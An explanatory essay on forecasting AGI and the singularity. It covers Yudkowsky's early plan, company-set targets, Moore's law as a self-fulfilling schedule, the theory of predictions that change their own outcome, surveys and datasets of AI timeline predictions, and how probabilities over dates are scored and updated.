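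A planner and a forecaster should also treat unlikely conditions differently. Yudkowsky admitted that he had assumed some improbable things, such as finding a funder, because the plan needed them and they seemed "worth a shot". That is sensible in a plan, since there is no point in planning for a lack of money if money is essential, but it is a mistake in a forecast, because needing an event does not make it more likely. He was more careful about effort. He considered a plan solid if it assumed that people would work at half their greatest capacity, and unworkable if it assumed they would work at full capacity.

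The conditions were not met, so nobody learned whether the conditional forecast was true. Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it had become obsolete after he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The institute dropped the idea of an AI industry and intended to build the seed AI with a private team. In January 2001, when another list member asked for the project's funding and staffing plans, Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. The institute still had to get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, raise money, and hire the engineers. Its target of 2008 was then seven years away. Missing that date was evidence about the institute's ability to raise money and finish a design, but it provided little evidence about what the design could have done.

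In 2016 DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought two years earlier, spent more than a hundred million dollars on staff alone and had far faster computers than anyone had in 2001. By 2021 it had not built a smarter-than-human machine. DeepMind was not following Yudkowsky's design, so this does not refute him, but it suggests that his estimate of a reasonable chance of success within four years was too high for that amount of money.

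### Dates that companies set for themselves

Some of the people who now set targets for AI also control the money and the engineers. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might fail completely to reach them, but that the public ought to know about them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

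OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether such a system counts as an intern is partly a matter of judgment, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI set the date, chose the definition and measured the results itself. A team running late can meet its target by working harder or by lowering its standard, and outsiders who see only the announcement can't tell which it did. Forecasters face the same temptation, so they ask someone else to decide whether an event has happened.

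OpenAI's second goal is better evidence for a forecast than Yudkowsky's target was, because OpenAI knows more about its unreleased systems than outsiders do and can direct a great deal of computing power at the problem. It also has reasons to announce an ambitious date, which may attract investors and staff. As a rough check, METR's doubling times imply between 2.8 and 6.1 doublings in the 18 months from September 2026 to March 2028. If the intern's "few days" means 24 working hours, the same kind of system would by then handle tasks of between one and ten working months. That is about the size of a research project, so the goal roughly fits the trend. This is weak confirmation, though, because OpenAI may have picked the date from the same kind of curve.

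People can also try to delay the event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down by "an extra year or two". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to make AI arrive ten or fifteen years sooner, but in 2025 he and Soares published a book calling for an international halt.

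Amodei's goal does not specify a date. An extra year is the difference between the date something happens and the date it would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the second date. Judging whether a slowdown worked therefore requires a projection of what would have happened without one, like the estimates Yudkowsky made in 2000 for a world where nobody intervened.

Forecasts are harder to check when people can change the date. The AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow things down. If companies do slow down and the system arrives in 2029, the forecasters can say that it would have arrived in 2027 without the slowdown. Somebody who had expected 2029, and thinks the slowdown had no effect, can say that the forecast was wrong. The arrival date alone can't settle the disagreement. The forecasters would have to state beforehand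 what would count as a slowdown, such as a certain cut in the computing power used for training, and how many months of delay they would expect from it.

### Moore's law as a schedule

A trend line is sometimes both a forecast and a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Armstrong and Sotala call his law a highly successful non-causal model, but add that what drives it remains an open question.

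Moore's law held partly because the chip industry used it as a timetable. From the early 1990s until 2016, chip companies published joint roadmaps that listed, year by year, how small the features on a chip would have to be and what equipment and materials this would require. Requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet were coloured red, which showed researchers where to work. The roadmap helped because no company could make the next generation of chips alone. A firm that made lenses or chemicals would invest in the next step only if it expected the others to be ready at the same time, and the shared schedule gave them all the same date. Moore said that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because any company that fell behind it would lose out to its competitors.

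When people keep to a schedule, the date stays fixed and the effort varies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The chart of transistor numbers is nearly straight only because companies hired more people whenever the work became harder. Anyone who extends the line is also predicting that companies will keep hiring more people, and that prediction becomes less safe as the cost rises. Intel planned its 10-nanometre chips for about 2016 but did not make them in volume until 2019.

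However, the timetable cannot be the whole explanation. Chips had been improving at a steady rate for about thirty years before the first joint roadmap, and the prices of many other technologies have fallen exponentially without one. The roadmap probably kept an existing trend regular. A forecaster could therefore mistake a long, smooth record for evidence of a process that nobody can alter, when part of the smoothness may come from people watching the chart and correcting for deviations.

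### Predicting a date that people can move

A date that people control can still be predictable. Railway companies decide when their trains leave, and passengers predict the times very well because the companies announce them and mostly keep to them. A singularity differs because many groups with conflicting aims influence the date, and none of them knows how much effort is required. These groups also read forecasts, and if they act on one, they may change the date and make the forecast wrong.

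Two papers published in 1954 dealt with this problem in general. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered price forecasts. If an economist predicts a high price for a crop, farmers plant more of it and the price falls. Herbert Simon considered opinion polls, which may persuade some voters to join the winning side and others to help the losing one. Contrary to what many people had concluded, both papers proved that a correct public prediction normally exists if people's response to it is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction causes only a small change in what happens.

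The proof is short when the prediction is a single date. Let a be the announced date and R(a) the date the event happens if a is announced. Suppose that R(a) always lies between some earliest date and some latest date. If the forecaster announces the earliest date, the event happens then or later, so R(a) − a is at least zero. If the forecaster announces the latest date, the event happens then or earlier, so R(a) − a is at most zero. If the difference changes continuously as a moves from the earliest date to the latest, it must equal zero for some a. For that date, R(a) = a and the announcement comes true.

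Suppose, for instance, that an early forecast alarms people, who then slow AI development down, while a late forecast reassures them:

R(a) = 2050 − 0.5(a − 2030)

Each year added to the announced date brings the event half a year closer.

| Announced date | Date of the event |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2050 |
| 2040 | 2045 |
| 2043 | mid-2043 |
| 2050 | 2040 |

Setting R(a) equal to a gives 1.5a = 3065, so a is about 2043.3. A forecaster who announces 2043 will be right, even though everyone reads the forecast and reacts to it.

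The theorem guarantees that such a date exists but does not show how to find it. One way would be to correct for the reaction repeatedly. A forecaster who starts with 2030 works out that announcing it would move the event to 2050, then that announcing 2050 would move it to 2040, and continues to 2045, 2042.5 and so on, halving the error at each step. But if people reacted three times as strongly, so that announcing a date one year later made the event happen a year and a half earlier, the same procedure would go from 2030 to 2050 to 2020, moving further from the correct date of 2038 each time. In both cases the forecaster has to know R, which requires a causal model of how governments, companies and investors react to forecasts. Pollsters can learn how voters react by studying many elections, but a singularity would happen at most once, so forecasters have no earlier ones to study.

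Announcing a date may also have too little effect on the actual date to matter. Among his rules of navigation, Yudkowsky quoted what he called Clemmensen's Law, which holds that no moderate change to the existing system would advance or delay the singularity by much. If moving the announced date by a year moved the event by only 0.05 years, every announced date between 2030 and 2050 would lead to an event between 2049 and 2050, and forecasters could ignore their own influence. The rule fits poorly with a plan to bring AI forward by ten years or more, unless the plan counts as a radical change.

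In the examples so far, announcing an earlier date makes the event happen later. The opposite could happen if investors fund AI when they expect it to succeed soon and hold back when they expect it to take decades. Suppose a forecast of 2032 would attract enough money for the event to happen in 2032, while a forecast of 2050 would discourage enough investment to delay it until 2050. Either forecast would then be correct if announced. Data on past progress can't be used to choose between them, because the outcome depends on which one people believe. A forecaster with enough influence would in practice be choosing the date. Chip companies were in a similar position when they all invested for a two-year cycle because they all expected one.

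If a forecast provokes an abrupt reaction, there may be no date that a forecaster can announce correctly. Suppose governments will ban the most advanced AI research only if the leading forecast is earlier than 2040. If the forecaster announces a date before 2040, the ban delays the singularity until 2055. If the forecaster announces 2040 or later, there is no ban and the singularity happens in 2035. Every possible announcement is therefore wrong, however well the forecaster understands AI and politics. The forecaster could still correctly predict in private what would follow from each announcement.

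Announcing a probability helps only if it makes the reaction gradual. Let p be the announced probability that the event will come before 2040. If governments impose the ban whenever p is at least 50 per cent, the true probability is zero at or above that threshold and one below it, so no value of p is correct. But if the chance of a ban rises smoothly with p, and for simplicity equals p, the event comes before 2040 with probability 1 − p, and a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. Real reactions probably lie between these cases. Many governments and companies acting separately would make the response more gradual, whereas a single law with a numerical trigger would make it abrupt.

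A forecaster may not want to announce the correct date even if there is one. In the first example, someone who wants as much time as possible would announce 2030, knowing it to be false, to delay the event until 2050. Someone who wants the event as soon as possible would announce 2050 and get it in 2040. Many readers have treated the population paper by von Foerster and colleagues as a warning meant to delay the event it predicts. Once the public suspects such motives, it will discount the announced date and react differently than the forecaster expected.

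## How dated predictions have fared and what a probability over dates means

People have been announcing dates for human-level AI since 1950, when Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass for human in about 30 per cent of short conversations. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists some later predictions that failed. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a date of 2010. But a few famous failures are weak evidence about how accurate such predictions are overall, because people remember them for having failed.

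### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of predictions, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had gathered by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. It contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which the predictor gave a 50 per cent chance if there was one, and the median answer to a survey. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he kept that date, since the list contained about as many of one as of the other. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the list, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, though Armstrong's method could put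 them 50 years apart.

The experts disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more. The most popular range was 16 to 25 years ahead, chosen in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anybody else. Predictors may favor dates about twenty years away because these make their work seem relevant but are too distant to embarrass them during their careers.

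The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how each person had reached the prediction. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, among others, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong redid the count using each predictor's field.

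| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After removing duplicates, survey results and entries collected in a biased way, and adding a few that were missing, AI Impacts had 65 predictions. Only 13 were from general-AI researchers since 2000, and their median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. These numbers are small, and the difference does not show which group is better informed. People who think general AI is close have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise.

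Public predictions also tend to be earlier than private opinions. AI Impacts compared the list with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. Somebody who expects AI next century has little reason to write an article about it, so even a complete list of published dates would probably skew early.

### Dates and lifetimes

In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He suspected that predictors were thinking of their own deaths. He named the law after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes had compared the years in which people publicly expected to copy their minds into computers with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the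 years matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data. In Kelly's own list of predictions, only about half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everybody would live to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, that people expect AI around the time they will die. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. If the strict version were true, each extra year of age would also shorten the predicted wait by about a year. In AI Impacts' cleaned data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017).

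Kelly's looser version is harder to test, because a 40-year-old who habitually says "twenty years" will fit it without thinking about death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that a wish to escape death should affect predictions of mind copying or a singularity more than predictions of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from dying. Maes could therefore have been right about the people she studied, though nobody can now check.

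### Predictions that someone has scored

Extrapolation did better than experts at predicting a narrower milestone, a computer program's defeat of the human world chess champion. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when this would happen. Only one of the 43 answers was the correct year, 1997. Thirteen were from 1992 to 1995, 28 were later than 1997, including 11 of 2010 or beyond, and one was "never". Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' performance and was almost exactly right. But unlike forecasters of general AI, he knew the threshold a program had to reach, because chess players and programs are rated on the same scale and the champion's rating was public.

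The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which described Levy's survey in 2013, also found a 1973 survey in which experts had done well. Their most common answer to when computers would have adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years". Most people would call that correct, but the answer set no upper limit, so it would also have been correct if AI had been a thousand years away.

It is also hard to know in advance which forecasters to trust. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that the founders of AI research, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, would have seemed the most reliable source at the time. But their estimate was very wrong, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, foresaw many of the field's difficulties. Volunteers who graded predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age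 of Spiritual Machines*, found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own grading was very inaccurate, so a forecaster's track record is more useful when someone else has assessed it.

### Fifty-six years from a change of wording

Surveys avoid some of the bias in published predictions by asking people who had not planned to announce a date. Four times since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when there will be a 50 per cent chance that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

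| Year of survey | 50 per cent year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Here the predicted date moved earlier, and the expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest survey, the 50 per cent year for when machines could automate every occupation was 2098, compared with 2042 for tasks. The gap was wider in the 2023 survey, with 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

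An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Different people answered the two questions in the earlier rounds, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the two medians cannot both be right. The survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of benchmarks, while people asked about occupations think of surgeons and judges. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions into one estimate and notes that the earlier dates from the question about tasks have been reported far more widely.

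The results also depend on who answered. About 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports their answers, excluding those from people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at academic venues. The results appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was still under an hour.

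Under a looser definition, the milestone may already have passed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. About 22 per cent thought such AI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Yet 52 per cent of the group thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

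Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that AI meets a demanding definition of the milestone only when it acquires the last required ability, by which time it may be far better than people at everything else. It could then become much more capable soon after the milestone. If it acquires the ability to do AI research early, a technological singularity could begin before the milestone.

### What the panels expect

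The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May that used a very demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

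The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. News reports that mention only 2050 leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

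This question is about the panel's future opinion, so it can be settled but is easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, experts estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist could have answered 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would not say AI had progressed rapidly. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed its wording after criticism, notably from titotal.

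Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

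The experts' longer forecast on the same measure is even more cautious, giving a 50% chance that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8, so the median answers imply about as much growth in the last eight months of 2026 as in the following three years. At 196 days per doubling, the slowest of METR's January rates, the horizon would pass 8 hours before the autumn of 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown, which they may have had reasons to expect.

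Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines about 1,800 people's forecasts of when "weakly general AI" will arrive. Its definition requires one system to pass a text-only Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and quickly learn an old video game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median as 2028 in October 2022. The median later moved to 2027, then back within a year. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028. The date was almost unchanged after nearly four years, so the remaining wait had fallen from about six years to two. Over the same period, the date for a stronger system, which must also assemble a complicated model car, moved from 2040 to October 2032.

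None of these milestones is a technological singularity. A system could learn a video game, or take over most office work, while people still understood and controlled what was happening. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers about AI that improves itself. The interviewees agreed that this was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Agreement on a date for AGI would not settle these disagreements.

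### What a timeline asserts

A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date of a milestone. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The remaining quarter covers later dates, including the possibility that its author is "fundamentally wrong about everything". The post gives a separate distribution, with a median of ten years, for how long AI will take to do half of those jobs once it is able to.

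A 25 per cent probability of AGI by 2027 is a degree of belief, not an observed frequency. It means that the forecaster should think three to one against are fair odds for a bet. Someone who says 5 per cent may have seen the same data and weighed it differently, in which case neither is making a simple factual error.

Degrees of belief still have to be coherent. The chance of AGI by 2040 can't be higher than the chance by 2050, and the chance that machines can do every task can't be higher than the chance that they can do every occupation. Checking for coherence can expose a mistake before the forecast dates arrive, but a coherent forecast can be wrong, such as a 99 per cent chance of AGI next week.

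If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. With 100 independent forecasts at 60 per cent, chance would typically move the observed share by about five percentage points. A forecaster whose events had a true probability of 70 per cent might therefore be hard to distinguish from a well-calibrated one.

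A scoring rule turns each forecast and outcome into a number. The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts, squares the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Low scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance. Announcing 70 per cent gives an expected score of

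0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Announcing 50 per cent would give 0.25, and announcing 100 per cent would give 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if, as here, nobody can improve their expected score by announcing a probability they do not believe. Without the squaring, an honest forecast would give 0.42 and announcing 100 per cent would give 0.30, so forecasters could improve their expected score by exaggerating.

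A singularity forecast can be scored against only one outcome. Suppose one person gives a singularity a 10 per cent chance by 2035 and another gives it 60 per cent. If it happens by then, the second person will have given it six times the probability that the first did, so we should trust the second person more than before. But events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, and the outcome would not show that 60 per cent was a better number than 40 or 90. Splitting the forecast into one question per year doesn't help much, because if a singularity has not happened by 2035, the answer for every earlier year is also "no".

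Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but skill at these may not carry over to more distant ones. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting the first human-level AI meets neither condition. They also distinguish "grind", hard work whose length managers can often estimate, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. MIRI gives the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, who reportedly said in the early 1920s that everyone in his audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see one of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a solution to a certain problem about irrational powers. The problem about powers was solved within a few years and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, but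 the Riemann hypothesis is still unproven.

### When the date keeps moving away

A forecaster has to update the probabilities for future dates even if nothing happens. Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone spreads a 50 per cent chance of a singularity evenly over the years 2026 to 2045, or 2.5 per cent a year, and gives the other 50 per cent to "later or never". If it has not happened by the end of 2035, the 25 per cent for those ten years is ruled out, leaving 75 per cent. The chance of a singularity between 2036 and 2045 is then 25/75, or one third.

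| No singularity by the end of | Chance by the end of 2045 | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2030 | 43% | 2.9% |
| 2035 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 2040 | 20% | 4.0% |

If no singularity has happened by the end of 2035, the forecaster's probability of one by 2045 falls from 50 per cent to one third, even though the probability of one in the coming year rises. The original forecast already allowed for this fall. In 2026 the forecaster sees a 25 per cent chance that a singularity will happen by the end of 2035, which would raise the probability to 100 per cent, and a 75 per cent chance that it will not, which would lower the probability to one third. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 50 per cent.

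The median date of a forecast can move later by more than a year for each year that passes without a singularity. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster spreads 50 per cent of the probability evenly over 2026 to 2045 and 30 per cent evenly over 2046 to 2105, and assigns 20 per cent to never. The median is 2045. If no singularity has occurred by the end of 2035, the median becomes 2070. It has moved 25 years later in ten years, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

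A forecaster can reasonably keep saying "twenty years away" indefinitely. If an event has the same 3.4 per cent chance of happening every year, as the decay of a radioactive atom might, its median date is always about twenty years ahead. The predictions in AI Impacts' dataset somewhat fit this pattern, since people before and after 2000 predicted similar waits.

Each year without a singularity is evidence about the rate at which one might occur. The chance of sixty years passing without one is one in eight if the median wait is twenty years, and about 60 per cent if it is eighty. Sixty uneventful years should therefore shift the odds almost fivefold towards the longer wait. A forecaster who still gives a median of twenty years needs new evidence, such as faster progress, to offset that shift.

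When a predicted date is pushed back, this counts most heavily against a method that assigned high probability to dates now past. A method that assigned a 90 per cent probability to a singularity before 2020 gave only a 10 per cent chance to what happened, whereas one that assigned 20 per cent gave it an 80 per cent chance. A vague range with no probability attached can't be tested this way, which is a reason to ask for the probability before the date arrives.

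The direction of revisions can also be informative, because a coherent forecaster who expected to move a date earlier next year would move it now. According to FutureSearch, most prominent forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025 and many moved them later during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Reversals like these can result from honest reactions to mixed news. One AI Futures author moved from 2032 to 2031, 2033 and then 2035, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains each change. The medians in AI Impacts' surveys have moved earlier all three times, which is mild evidence that researchers were reacting too slowly, since three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

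### Whether to give a number at all

Some people object to giving any probability for an event like the singularity. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, or when a new invention will become obsolete. Forecasting AI involves some of the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes abilities that appeared suddenly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers do not yet know whether better methods could forecast such jumps.

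The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to set limits to reasonable opinion instead of choosing one number. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, multiplied three probabilities:

- that people build human-level AI within 100 years, between 0.1 and 0.9
- that such machines then rapidly improve themselves, between 0.1 and 0.9
- that this transforms the world beyond recognition, between 0.2 and 0.9

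The product runs from 0.2 per cent to about 73 per cent. With narrower ranges that Nielsen considered moderate, it runs from about 1 to 51 per cent. He argued that anyone whose estimates fell outside the ranges was claiming to understand brains and computers better than anybody does.

A commenter replied that the answer depends on how many steps one chooses. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half a range of 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the minimum overall probability from 0.2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. Nielsen answered that dividing a step cannot change its probability. He is right, but the smaller steps must then have narrower or higher ranges, so there can be no general rule about which probabilities are reasonable for an uncertain step. His ranges are judgements about three particular claims, and someone with different judgements can reject them.

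The usual defence of precise probabilities is that people have to act. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $5 billion if the singularity came by 2045. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 20 per cent. A government that refuses to estimate the chance and does not buy the measure is acting as if the chance were below 20 per cent, so it might as well state a number that others can criticise. Critics can reply that a number implied by a decision is not necessarily based on evidence, and that writing "23 per cent" hides how little evidence supports it. A single figure can also hide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81 per cent, and another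 quarter gave at most 30 per cent.

Giving a range acknowledges this ignorance, but a range of 10 to 60 per cent doesn't settle whether to buy the measure. A wide enough range will never help with any decision, and no outcome can count against it. In 2013 MIRI advised a compromise, arguing that nobody should be 70 per cent confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70 per cent confident that it was more than 100 years away. This leaves at least a 30 per cent chance that AI arrives within a century and at least a 30 per cent chance that it takes more than 30 years. Someone could use these limits to justify long-term research without choosing a median date.

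Planners can also look for actions that work reasonably well whatever the date. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three ways of preparing for a singularity.

| Plan | By 2035 | 2036 to 2055 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow training of specialists | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Some of both | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The mixed plan is never the best, but it is never more than two points worse than the best, whereas emergency measures can fall four points short and slow training seven. A planner who can't assign probabilities might choose the mixed plan for that reason. A planner who puts the chance of a singularity by 2035 between about 23 and 56 per cent, and divides the remaining probability equally between the other two columns, would choose it too. Two people who disagree about the date may therefore choose the same plan.

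This method still requires judgement about dates. Adding a column for a singularity next week, or one for the year 3000, might change which plan has the smallest shortfall. Planners leave such columns out because they consider those dates too unlikely or too remote to matter, and judging a date too unlikely is a rough estimate of probability.
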